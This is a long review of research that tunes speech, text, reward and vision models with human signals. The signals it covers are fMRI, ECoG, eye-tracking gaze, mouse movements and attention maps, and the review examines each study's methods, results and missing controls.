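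Speech models take in sound instead of text. They can predict activity in the brain's late language regions, which deal with meaning, but earlier research found that they do so mostly by representing low-level features of sound. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tried to correct this by training the models directly to predict activity in those regions.

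Moussa and colleagues used fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. Each person heard 6.4 hours of audio and had 11,543 brain images taken, one about every two seconds. The researchers trained on 24 stories, used two to decide when to stop training and kept one for testing.

Moussa and colleagues tuned three models. Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT had learned from about 960 hours of audio by predicting masked parts of it. Whisper had learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text, and they used only its encoder, the half that processes the sound. Each model had 12 main layers and about 90 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

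Audio is sampled much faster than brain images, so Moussa and colleagues first had to align the two. They slid a 16-second window along the audio in steps of 0.1 seconds, then used a smoothing filter to reduce the result to the rate of the brain images. Because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, they let each image depend on the audio from the previous ten seconds.

They also dropped noisy voxels, keeping only those with a noise ceiling above 0.4, which left between 30,000 and 50,000 per person. The tuning targets came from the late language regions and the auditory cortex.

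During tuning, the model's outputs for successive slices of sound, o₁ to o_N, are averaged, and a linear projection head (the matrix W) turns the average into a predicted brain image:

loss = ‖W · mean(o₁, …, o_N) − y‖²

Here y is the recorded image. Training updates the projection head and the model's main layers but not the first stage, which extracts features from the raw sound. The loss has no task term. Moussa and colleagues tuned a separate copy of each model for each listener.

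They measured brain alignment on held-out audio with a new linear readout, relative to each voxel's noise ceiling. Alignment with the late language regions rose by about 30 percent in Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT but did not rise significantly in Whisper. None of the three improved significantly in the primary auditory regions.

Moussa and colleagues next asked how much of the alignment depended on low-level sound. They predicted the model's activity from a simple feature, such as the sound's frequency content or its sequence of speech sounds, and subtracted that prediction. If B is the original alignment and B′ is what remains, the feature's impact is

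R = 100 × (B − B′) / B

If alignment falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the impact is 75 percent. After brain-tuning, the average impact in late language regions fell in all three models, including Whisper, so the models' predictions of these regions relied more on information that the simple features did not capture.

Scores also rose on most of the practical tasks: transcribing speech, identifying which speech sounds a clip contained, recognizing single words, working out what a spoken command asks for, and classifying sentences by their phonetic type. The exception was emotion recognition, where one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse. Moussa and colleagues consider it the least semantic of the tasks, since much of the answer can be inferred from tone of voice.

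### What can replace the recordings

Moussa and colleagues trained four kinds of control. Each removes a different possible explanation for the gains.

| Control | Training target | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled recordings | The same fMRI data, moved in blocks to the wrong audio | Generally worse than the pretrained model |
| Larger speech model | Activity in the decoder of Whisper Medium, with about 800 million parameters | Level with the pretrained model or better, but generally below brain-tuning |
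| More audio | The model's original training objective, applied to the stories | About the same as the pretrained model |
| Text model | Activity in GPT-2 Medium or Llama 2 for the same stories | Better than the pretrained model on two tasks |

The shuffled control shows that the pairing of audio with recordings matters. It moves whole blocks of fMRI images, which keeps much of the signal's slow rise and fall, so it is stricter than scrambling every image separately. But tuning on the wrong pairings made the models worse, so the comparison with the pretrained model matters more. The brain-tuned models generally outperformed that model too. The extra-audio control rules out that they improved only because they were trained on a few more hours of speech.

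Of the controls, the text-model one most challenges the idea that the targets have to come from a brain. Moussa and colleagues ran it only with Wav2vec2.0. Tuning on Llama 2 improved the model's performance on two tasks, identifying speech sounds and classifying phonetic sentence types, the same two that had gained most from brain-tuning. On both, the version tuned on Llama 2 did slightly better than the brain-tuned one.

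Moussa and colleagues take this as support for their account. A text model has rich information about meaning and none about sound, so if it helps with the same tasks as the brain data, the brain data probably added information about meaning too. But a text model also represents which words are present and which are likely to follow, and either could help a speech model identify sounds. Phonetic sentence type records which of three sets in a speech corpus a sentence came from. The corpus's designers chose those sets for their sounds, so the label has little to do with what the sentence means.

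In a more direct test, Moussa and colleagues paired about 2,000 words with words of similar meaning and words of similar sound, then compared the distances between them inside the model. Pretrained speech models place words that sound alike closer together than words with similar meanings. This gap narrowed in the late layers of the brain-tuned Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, which is better evidence of a shift toward meaning than the phonetic tasks provide.

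Brain-tuning substantially raised Whisper's task scores, which had often been near chance, but barely changed its alignment with the late language regions. Task performance can therefore improve without a similar gain in brain alignment. The full Whisper model transcribes speech well, so the low initial scores suggest that the encoder contained useful information that the tests couldn't extract. Brain-tuning may have made that information easier to read out. Training on a linear readout can't fully explain this, though, because the control tuned on the larger Whisper used the same method and often stayed near chance.

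### Which layers improve

For every task except transcription, Moussa and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to each layer's activity while keeping the model frozen. They averaged the probe scores over all the layers, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that the best layer improved. For example, if three layers score 50, 70 and 50 percent before tuning and 50, 70 and 70 percent afterwards, the average rises from about 57 to 63 percent, but the best layer still scores 70 percent.

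In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) measured how well each layer of Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT predicts brain activity. Before brain-tuning, the layers just above the middle best predicted activity in late language regions, and the last layers did about as badly as the first. After brain-tuning, alignment with these regions mostly increased with depth, and the late layers became the best predictors. In the primary auditory regions, alignment stayed about the same for the early layers and fell for the later ones.

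The probes gave similar results. Early and middle layers remained best at recovering the spectrum of the sound. For speech sounds and phonetic sentence types, the pretrained models' performance peaked above the middle layers and then declined, while the brain-tuned models kept improving into their late layers. Brain-tuning hardly changed how accurately the models recognized single words or which layers did so best. Moussa and Toneva suggest that the pretrained models may already have been good enough at this task, or that the test, with just 35 possible words, may be solvable from simple cues such as the number of speech sounds.

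Much of the average gain therefore comes from late layers that had performed poorly before. The gain may still matter, because these layers specialize in predicting masked audio, and brain-tuning replaces that objective with one that rewards information about language. But some other objective might also improve the late layers, and the success of the Llama 2 targets suggests that at least one does.

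The order from sound to meaning also resembles the sequence of processing stages in the human brain. Moussa and Toneva regard this as the main benefit, because a model with separate stages is more useful for studying how people process speech. But the result is partly due to the method. The projection head takes its input from the end of the network, and most of the voxels it predicts are in late language regions, so training pushes the last layers toward those regions most directly.

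### Tuning on several listeners at once

In the first speech study, the gains shrank when Moussa and colleagues used less brain data, or larger models with the same amount of data. Researchers can get more data by pooling recordings from several people, but brains differ in size and shape, and a voxel in one brain has no exact counterpart in another.

In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) projected everyone's data onto a standard map of the cortex and kept about 30,000 points in the auditory and language areas, so that one projection head could serve all the listeners. The training data came from three people who each heard 84 stories, about 16 hours of audio. For each stretch of audio, the model predicted the first person's response and updated its weights, then did the same for the second and third. This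 worked better than averaging the three responses, which may discard useful information about individuals.

They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, changing every weight means learning 589,824 numbers. LoRA instead learns two thin matrices, 768 by 8 and 8 by 768, with 12,288 numbers in total, and adds their product to the original weights. The corrections came to 0.6 percent of the model's parameters. Training more parameters did not help, probably because fMRI data are too noisy and scarce to determine so many weights.

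The jointly tuned models reached the same brain alignment as the pretrained ones with about a fifth as much data for fitting each person's readout. That figure excludes the many hours of recordings from the three listeners used for tuning. With all the readout data, alignment was up to 50 percent higher than in the pretrained models.

The saving was about as large for people whose recordings were not used in the tuning. A model tuned on a single listener needed roughly twice as much data from these new people as the jointly tuned model did. The two approaches worked equally well for new people when the tuning used less than six hours of audio. With more audio, single-listener tuning levelled off while joint tuning kept improving.

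Moussa and Toneva also tested the models on 16 people from another dataset, who had listened to a 56-minute fictional story. Joint tuning on the Moth stories improved alignment with these listeners almost as much as tuning on their own brain data. The models had evidently learned something that holds across people, stories and scanning projects. The 2019 BERT study could show generalization only across readers of one chapter.

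The brain-tuned models' scores on speech sounds and phonetic sentence type rose with more brain data and never fell below the pretrained model's, but in the end they only matched those of a version tuned on Llama 2. That version had lower brain alignment than the brain-tuned models, and its alignment levelled off as the data increased.

Tuning on Llama 2 took 250 passes through the data, compared with 30 for tuning on brain data. But it needs only the audio and a transcript, which cost far less than scanning a person for 16 hours.

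### From blood flow to electrodes

If tuning on fMRI teaches a model about the brain's response to language and not just about blood flow, the tuning should also help the model predict other kinds of brain recording. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, tested this with electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of a patient's brain for clinical reasons.

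They tuned WavLM, another speech model, on fMRI from three people who each listened to between 94 and 103 stories. Then they froze the model and fitted readouts to recordings from 1,268 electrodes across nine patients who heard a 30-minute podcast. The readouts predicted the strength of each electrode's activity between 70 and 200 cycles per second, which reflects the combined firing of nearby neurons. The fMRI data had one image every two seconds, while the electrode data had 20 measurements a second.

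The tuned models predicted the electrode recordings better in every brain region that Vaidya and colleagues examined, and most of all in the auditory cortex. The improvement was small but very consistent across electrodes. A signal sampled every two seconds can't directly show changes faster than one cycle in four seconds. Tuning reduced the power of the prediction error by 1.16 percent for changes slower than that and by 0.60 percent for faster ones.

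Tuning on slow fMRI data can improve the model's predictions of faster brain activity because the model gets its timing from the audio, which it processes in fine detail. The fMRI signal only has to indicate which features of speech matter to the brain. Vaidya and colleagues tested this further by halving the rate of the fMRI data to one image every four seconds. Models tuned on these data predicted the electrode recordings almost as well. Most of the usable fMRI signal varies over ten seconds or more, so discarding the faster part mainly removed noise.

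This transfer was more consistent than that from MEG to fMRI in the BERT study. It also kept improving with more data, but only logarithmically, so each doubling of the number of stories added about the same amount. For brain-computer interfaces, where electrode data are scarce, even a small gain from existing fMRI recordings could be worthwhile.

The study is also a partial check on the work by Toneva's group, since a different team used a different speech model and found that tuning on fMRI improved brain alignment. However, both groups used the same public collection of Moth recordings, and Vaidya and colleagues were predicting brain responses, so their results are not evidence for or against the claimed gains in language tasks.

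### Tuning text models toward and away from the brain

Unlike speech models, text models learn about meaning from enormous amounts of writing, so it is less obvious what brain recordings could add to them. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) took the opposite approach and tried to remove what a text model has in common with the brain.

The study used BERT, GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, along with fMRI recordings from eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter and six people reading 11 Moth stories. Each model had one output for its usual language task and another that predicted the recordings. In the "brain-misaligned" model, the second output still learned to predict the recordings. But training reversed the sign of its error signal before passing it to the rest of the model, which therefore learned representations that made the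 prediction harder. The language loss kept the model's ability to predict words from deteriorating.

This kind of training could damage a model whatever the target, so Merlin and Toneva also trained a brain-preserving model for comparison, in the same way but with the fMRI images in the wrong order. They compared the two models only where the one trained on correctly ordered images had clearly lost brain alignment and both still predicted words about equally well.

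They then fitted probes for more than 200 language datasets covering grammar, meaning, word structure, reasoning and longer passages. A model won on a dataset if its score was higher by a statistically significant amount. The brain-preserving models won significantly more often overall. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but just missed significance for GPT-2 on the Harry Potter data, and it was inconsistent for GPT-2 on the Moth stories, where the training had removed less brain alignment.

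Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, which is a stronger claim than the experiment can support. Activity in language areas depends on the grammar and meaning of what a person reads, so a model's information about grammar and meaning helps to predict it. Training that removes whatever predicts brain activity will tend to remove this information, and the probes will find less of it. The same would probably happen if the target were another language model's activity. The result does show that brain alignment in these models partly reflects linguistic information that matters for other tasks, rather than being only an accidental correlation.

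A third version, without the reversal, was tuned to predict the brain better. It beat the brain-preserving model in every combination of model and dataset, with the clearest gains in grammar and meaning. But training on mismatched images may have harmed the brain-preserving model. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* also reports that the brain-tuned version did better than the original pretrained model in most settings and worse in some. These win counts don't measure how large the differences were.

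In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) tuned both monolingual and multilingual language models on fMRI from people who had read stories in both English and Chinese. Earlier work had found that the two languages share representations of meaning in bilingual brains, so tuning on brain data from one language might help a model with the other.

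When the tuning and test languages were the same, the single-language English model improved on seven of nine GLUE tasks and the multilingual model on eight. When the languages differed, the English model improved on eight and the multilingual model on all nine. On a similar set of seven Chinese tasks, the single-language model improved on six and the multilingual model on all seven, whether or not the languages matched.

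These counts don't measure the size of the gains, and some could easily arise by chance. If tuning had no effect and each of nine independent tasks were equally likely to go up or down, at least seven would go up 9 percent of the time, and at least eight 2 percent of the time. The results together are more convincing than any one of them, although tasks that share a model are not really independent.

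Tuning in the other language worked at least as well. This fits the idea of shared meaning, but it could also happen if the language of the recordings hardly mattered. To separate these explanations, Negi and colleagues compared bilingual readers' recordings with those of people who spoke one language. The bilingual data gave better results on six of seven tasks, and the team attributes the transfer between languages to the bilingual brain. However, differences in the quality or amount of data between the two groups could have a similar effect.

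Language areas may be the wrong target for some abilities, because the human brain seems to handle language and reasoning in largely separate systems. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) therefore used fMRI from people doing deductive reasoning to steer and fine-tune large language models. *Inducing human like biases in moral reasoning LMs* tried to improve moral reasoning with fMRI and reported inconclusive results.

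### Brain-tuned models as model organisms

Toneva, who worked on most of these studies, now presents brain-tuning mainly as a tool for neuroscience. In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study to learn about others. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that pretrained AI models are similar. Nobody designed them to test a theory of the brain, and researchers have to discover how they work before drawing conclusions from them. But researchers can alter an AI model's internal workings far more freely than those of a human brain.

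A high brain alignment score is not enough for this purpose. Toneva gives the example of text models that predict activity in the auditory cortex, although they have never processed sound. Longer written words tend to have more speech sounds, so a model that represents the number of letters can predict activity in a brain area that responds to the number of sounds. When Toneva's group removed information about word length from a text model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

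In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) criticises such scores more broadly. None of the language models Jia analysed passed stricter tests for alignment, and the controls could explain the apparent successes. Jia did not test brain-tuning, but brain-tuning trains a model to raise this kind of score. If accidental correlations can raise the score, tuning could teach the model to exploit them more thoroughly.

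Toneva answers that brain-tuned speech models predict brain activity for new people and new stories using features beyond word length, some of them not yet identified. This generalization rules out quirks of one listener or recording session as the explanation, but not a correlation that holds throughout English, such as the one between letters and sounds. To find such correlations, researchers would have to remove candidate features from the tuned models one at a time, as Toneva's group did with word length.

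Llama 2 can match brain data as a training target for language tasks, and an engineer who wants a better speech model has little reason to pay for scanning if a text model will do. This matters less to a neuroscientist who wants a model that resembles the brain, because the recordings were a better training target than Llama 2 for that purpose. *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning of Language Models Leads to More Powerful and Generalizable Models* (Bilgin, St-Laurent and colleagues, 2025) also presents tuning as a way to build better models of the brain. Toneva acknowledges that large models need far more brain data than a single study usually provides, and that researchers are still working out how to map a model onto a brain so that the comparison is meaningful.

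## Eye-tracking and EEG as training signals for language models

Recording where someone looks on a screen costs much less than scanning their brain for 16 hours, and eye movements also depend on how the reader processes the text. Researchers have therefore tried gaze as a training signal for language models, first on small reading tasks and more recently on the human preference data used to train chatbots.

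### What eye movements show

A reader's eyes pause on one word (a fixation), jump to another, and sometimes jump back to earlier text (a regression). First fixation duration is the length of the first pause on a word. Total reading time is the sum of all pauses on the word, including those made when the eyes return to it. Go-past time runs from the first look at a word until the eyes move on to later text, so it includes any rereading of earlier text.

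Long fixations and regressions are often signs of difficulty. According to research reviewed in *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025), grammatical errors tend to cause quick regressions and longer first fixations, while implausible meanings mainly affect later measures such as total reading time. But people also look longer at long or rare words, so a long fixation doesn't by itself show whether the reader was confused, interested or just reading a long word.

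### Early work with reading data

The simplest way to use gaze is as an input, with a few numbers attached to each word. Someone then has to record or predict gaze for every new text. Alternatively, the model can learn to predict gaze as a second task, as in co-training on brain data, and afterwards it needs only the text. Gaze can also serve as a target for attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each word. If a reader spends 400, 200 and 200 milliseconds on three words, the target weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. (Some vision networks learn in a similar way from maps of where people look.)

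Much of the early work used ZuCo, a corpus that combines eye-tracking with EEG. The eye-tracker shows when a reader looks at each word, so researchers can match the EEG to words during ordinary reading. The corpus is small. Its first part has 300 sentences and 12 readers, and its second has 349 sentences and 18 readers, according to *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024). In 2019 Nora Hollenstein, who led the work on ZuCo, and colleagues added its gaze and EEG measures to models that found names in text and classified relations and sentiment. They reported significant gains over the same models without these measures. The later studies of chatbot preferences use gaze but not EEG, probably because software can now predict gaze for any text.

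A closer match to human readers can make a language model worse. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) tuned models so that surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is to the model, better predicted how long people spent reading the word. The tuning worked, but the models got worse at predicting text and at other language tasks. Reading times may depend too much on the last few words to be a good guide to language as a whole. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) found that the models that best predict reading times resemble n-gram models, which use only a few preceding words.

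### Predicted gaze in a reward model

A reward model is a network trained on human preferences to score a chatbot's answers. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where r is an answer's score and σ turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the model gives it a 73 percent chance of being the one people chose.

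These pairs record which answer someone preferred but not how they read it. In GazeReward, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues added gaze measures to the reward model's input. They generated these measures with two existing gaze predictors, trained on ZuCo and similar collections and kept frozen, rather than recording people reading the answers. One predicts total reading time. The other, built on the language model RoBERTa, predicts five measures, including first fixation duration and the number of fixations.

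In GazeReward, a small network turns the gaze measurements for each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of the same length as the reward model's token vectors. One version places the gaze vectors before the text, between two markers. Another adds each gaze vector to the vector of the matching token.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained the reward models on either 6,567 pairs from OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, or 5,938 pairs from HelpSteer2, another preference dataset. They also tested the OASST1 models on RewardBench, a broader benchmark. The table shows how often each model scored the preferred answer higher, first without gaze data and then for the best version with it.

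| Starting model | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.2% | 54.7% → 62.3% | 46.9% → 58.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% | 50.9% → 58.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 71.0% | 54.1% → 58.7% | 41.2% → 60.5% |

On average, every gaze version beat its text-only counterpart, so the improvement is unlikely to be a chance result of one design. Its size is less certain, partly because the table reports the best of six versions for the Llama models and three for Mistral, chosen by their test results. The OASST1 test set also has only 416 pairs, so the gain for Llama 3 8B Instruct amounts to about 18 more correct pairs. On RewardBench, where guessing gives 50 percent, two of the three text-only models did worse than chance. The large gain for Mistral may therefore reflect a poor baseline more than a benefit from gaze.

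### Building on predicted gaze

A better reward model is useful only if it leads to a better chatbot or cheaper training. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used a GazeReward-style model to train chatbots. They also tried using predicted gaze to divide an ordinary reward model's score R among the tokens of an answer:

rᵢ = R · exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ)

Here tᵢ is the predicted total reading time for token i. If three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2, they receive 9, 24 and 67 percent of the reward. The reward then gives some indication of which words mattered, instead of being a single score for the whole answer.

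With the divided reward, a Llama-based chatbot finished improving after about 22 training steps instead of 41, and a Mistral one after 31 instead of 53. The GazeReward-style model reduced the number of steps by a similar amount. The benefit was faster training, since a separate reward model scored the final chatbots about the same with and without gaze data.

But dividing the reward may have helped for reasons other than gaze. Galliamov and colleagues cite earlier work that sped up training by dividing the reward according to the reward model's own attention, but they did not compare the two methods. They found that the predictor assigned more gaze to verbs (0.27 on average) and nouns (0.23) than to determiners such as "the" (0.04), so a simple rule that favoured nouns and verbs might work equally well.

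Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, modified GazeReward to reflect the fact that readers take in text around the word they are looking at. In English, this region extends about 3 or 4 letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours, with weights proportional to

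exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance in tokens. The width σ has separate values for the left and right, which training adjusts.

With Llama 3 8B and the gaze vectors placed before the text, spreading raised GazeReward's accuracy from 69.2 to 74.8 percent on OASST1, from 59.5 to 62.6 on HelpSteer2, and from 65.7 to 74.2 on UltraFeedback. Lee and colleagues did not train a text-only model, so their experiments do not show that adding gaze data improves on text alone. Some of the gain may come from avoiding bad runs, because the standard deviation of accuracy on OASST1 across six runs was 4.9 points without spreading and 1.3 with it.

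The evidence that the spread needs to resemble human reading is weak. An equal spread in both directions reached 74.2 percent on OASST1, and the 0.6-point difference is well within the variation between runs. A fixed spread four times as wide on the right, close to the human ratio, reached only 71.5 percent. On HelpSteer2, training made the spread wider on the left. The largest gain was on UltraFeedback, where the preferences come from an AI model, so that gain is not evidence that the method captures how human judges read.

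### Information about people or about the text

A gaze predictor calculates its output from the text alone. Let T be the text, G the predicted gaze and P a person's preference. Because T completely determines G,

I(P; G | T) = 0

which means that G provides no information about P beyond what is already in T. A reward model with enough data and capacity could learn to calculate anything useful in G for itself.

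Predicted gaze can still be useful. Reward models often learn from only a few thousand pairs, and a ready-made feature can spare them from having to learn it from so little data. The predictor was also trained on data from real readers, so their behaviour could help indirectly. The same issue arises when a model that predicts neural responses replaces brain recordings.

To test whether GazeReward's gains depend on human gaze data, researchers could retrain the gaze predictor with reading times assigned to the wrong words, then use it in an otherwise identical reward model. They could also replace predicted gaze with word length and word frequency, or with features from RoBERTa before its training on gaze. If these substitutes worked as well, the gains would have come from an extra text feature, not from what the recordings revealed about people. Random numbers would be another control. The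 published comparisons for GazeReward and the two studies that built on it include none of these controls.

### Recordings of people judging answers

Real gaze can contain information that the text doesn't. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues recorded the gaze of 24 people as they read and compared answers from OASST1. The dataset covers 360 prompts with two answers each. Three people worked on each set of prompts and could skip any prompt they didn't feel qualified to judge.

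Readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers. The average difference in total reading time was 0.20 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, choosing the answer with the shorter reading time per word would pick the preferred one in about 58 percent of pairs. Word length doesn't explain this, because the preferred answers had slightly longer words. But the preferred answers were also longer overall, and people may skim long answers. The preference labels came from the original OASST1 volunteers, so they didn't always match the preferences of the people whose eyes the team recorded.

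The team then repeated the analysis with gaze from the RoBERTa-based predictor used in GazeReward. The difference in total reading time shrank to 0.12 standard deviations, and the difference in the number of fixations was no longer significant, but the difference in first fixation duration remained. For answers on which all three readers had agreed, real gaze differed significantly between preferred and rejected answers on all three measures, while predicted gaze did not differ significantly on any. The predictor therefore missed some of the differences in how people read the two kinds of answer. *Improving Vision-LLMs with Human Cognitive Signals*, by Lopez Cardona, Abadal and Arapakis, proposes comparing real and synthetic gaze as training signals for models that process images and text.

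The recordings also give little reason to force a model's attention to follow human gaze. Attention patterns in newer Llama models matched the readers' gaze less well than those in older ones, even though the newer models were trained on more data.

### Gaze in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking feedback with DPO to control the sentiment of generated text. Bondar and colleagues used gaze data to teach Mistral 7B to recognize grammatical sentences.

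They had 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and recordings from 38 readers. To the usual DPO loss they added a weighted penalty:

gaze penalty = cos(h₁, h₀) × ‖g₁ − g₀‖

Here h₁ and h₀ are the model's representations of the two sentences, and g₁ and g₀ are lists of gaze measures. The penalty pushes the representations apart most strongly when people read the two sentences very differently. The trained model needs no gaze data, and the table shows its accuracy on new sentences.

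| Training | Sentences similar to the training set | Different kinds of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the cosine term only | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| DPO with recorded gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |

Separating the two representations without using gaze data produced about half of the improvement over plain DPO. The rest may reflect what readers found difficult, or it may arise because multiplying by the gaze distance changes the strength of the penalty. The two gaze lists also came from different people, so a large distance might only mean that one of them read slowly. Assigning the distances to the wrong sentence pairs would distinguish between these explanations. Bondar and colleagues also added synthetic gaze data for 30 more sentence pairs, which made almost no difference.

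### Gaze and mouse movements in ordinary use

For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected data in a setting closer to everyday chatbot use. Fifty-nine crowd workers asked chatbots about topics of their choice while software recorded their mouse movements and estimated their gaze from a webcam. In 695 cases, the workers compared two answers side by side.

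Reward models that used only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55 percent of the time. A classifier that also used gaze and mouse movements, including how long workers spent on each answer and how far they read, reached 64 percent. It reached 63 percent without gaze and 61 percent without the mouse data. These signals came from the worker making the choice, so they could reveal preferences that the text alone could not. The 64 percent is probably too high, though, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the classifier. Without that selection, accuracy was 61 percent.

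Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a version of DPO. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Preferences predicted without gaze, mainly from mouse movements, raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.12 for a text-only reward model. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, and using gaze without the mouse data gave 0.11. The team suspects that the training overfitted to noise in the webcam data. Mouse movements are much easier to collect than gaze data, and the team warns that the results could encourage companies to track users' mouse movements, or even their eyes, without consent.

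## Matching vision networks to human attention maps

Vision networks can also learn from human attention. One way is to ask people to mark the parts of a picture that help them recognize the object, then train a network to rely on the same parts. This doesn't require an eye-tracker, and each mark refers to a particular place in a picture, unlike a judgment about which pictures look alike.

### Collecting maps with a game

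In *Learning what and where to attend* (2018), Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues collected human attention maps with an online game called ClickMe. The player sees an ImageNet photograph labeled with its category and paints over the most informative parts with the mouse. An image classifier, VGG16, receives only the painted parts. The round ends when the classifier ranks the correct category in its top five, or after seven seconds, and players earn more points for finishing sooner. In total, 1,235 people produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs.

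Each pixel's importance in the averaged map is the share of players who painted it. In pictures of animals, players nearly always chose the face. In pictures of vehicles, they favoured parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

To check that these parts matter for recognition, Linsley and colleagues showed 120 other people partly hidden pictures and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. People who saw the regions chosen in ClickMe reached their best accuracy once 6 percent of the pixels were visible. Those who saw regions from SALICON, a dataset based on mouse movements during free viewing, reached their best only when the whole picture was visible.

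The maps are still deliberate reports, not recordings of brain activity. The experiment shows that the painted parts are enough for quick recognition, but people may normally use the rest of the picture too. Players may also have learned what their artificial partner recognized most easily, although the maps were strongly correlated with maps from an earlier version of the game played by two people. Each photograph had an average of 2.4 maps, so many of the averaged maps depend on only two or three people.

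The team first used the maps to train a ResNet-50 with an added attention module, which strengthens or weakens features at each place in the picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 36.3 percent of test pictures correctly. Adding the module raised this to 46.1 percent, and training the module on the human maps raised it to 50.7 percent. Training it on simple boxes around the objects worked less well, so the detail in the maps was useful. The maps did not help a ResNet-50 without the attention module.

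### A trade-off with accuracy

To compare a network with the ClickMe players, researchers need an importance map for the network as well. They can calculate one from its gradients:

g(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values and f(x) is the network's score for a category. The gradient measures, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, calculated these maps for 84 networks. They measured the rank correlation between each network's map and the human one, then divided it by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. A raw correlation of 0.25 therefore counts as a match of 38 percent.

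No network did much better than that. DenseNet121, a convolutional network, matched people best, and more accurate networks matched them less well. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8 percent on ImageNet, had a match of only 22 percent, the same as a network with 63 percent accuracy.

People tend to paint near the middle of a picture, so Fel and colleagues also scored the average of all the human maps as if it were a network's map. This average map, though the same for every picture, scored at least as well as half of the networks.

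Fel and colleagues suggest that the most accurate networks may be using shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that often appear with certain objects. They also say these networks may have become better than people at the task, but that errors in ImageNet's labels make this hard to judge.

### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues then trained networks to have more human-like gradients, with a method they called the neural harmonizer. Its loss is

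total loss = classification loss + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ ‖θ‖²

where g is the network's importance map, φ is the human one, and the last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes. At the coarse sizes, a network gets credit for relying on roughly the right region even if the details are wrong.

The function z subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. For example, a map with the values 1, 1, 1 and 5 becomes 0, 0, 0 and 1.73. A map with values a thousand times larger gives the same result, so the network can't lower the loss just by scaling its gradients. Setting negative values to zero limits the comparison to regions that either map marks as important.

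Fel and colleagues harmonized four networks using all of ImageNet's training pictures, but applied the human term only to pictures that had ClickMe maps. A vision transformer (ViT) changed the most. Its match with the human maps rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, and its accuracy improved by about 4 percent. The other three networks also matched the human maps better and became at least slightly more accurate.

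The harmonized networks therefore avoided the trade-off in that they matched people far better than other networks of similar accuracy, though they were still less accurate than the best networks in the comparison. Fel and colleagues did not harmonize the largest models because of the cost, and say these models might need more human maps.

A high match on new pictures shows that the network learned to produce human-like gradients, but gradients can misrepresent what a network uses. Suppose the score depends on a feature of strength s through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At s = 6 the score is 0.998, and removing the feature would cut it to 0.5. Yet the gradient is only 0.002, because a slight change in the feature's strength barely changes the score. A gradient-based map would therefore miss a feature that the decision depends on.

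A behavioural test avoids this problem. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with 1 to 100 percent of the important parts visible, measured how quickly accuracy rose as more appeared, and ran the same test on the networks. The harmonized ViT matched the human curve more closely than the ordinary one, although it was not trained on this task. However, the visible parts came from the two-player version of the game, so a network trained to rely on the parts people paint has an advantage.

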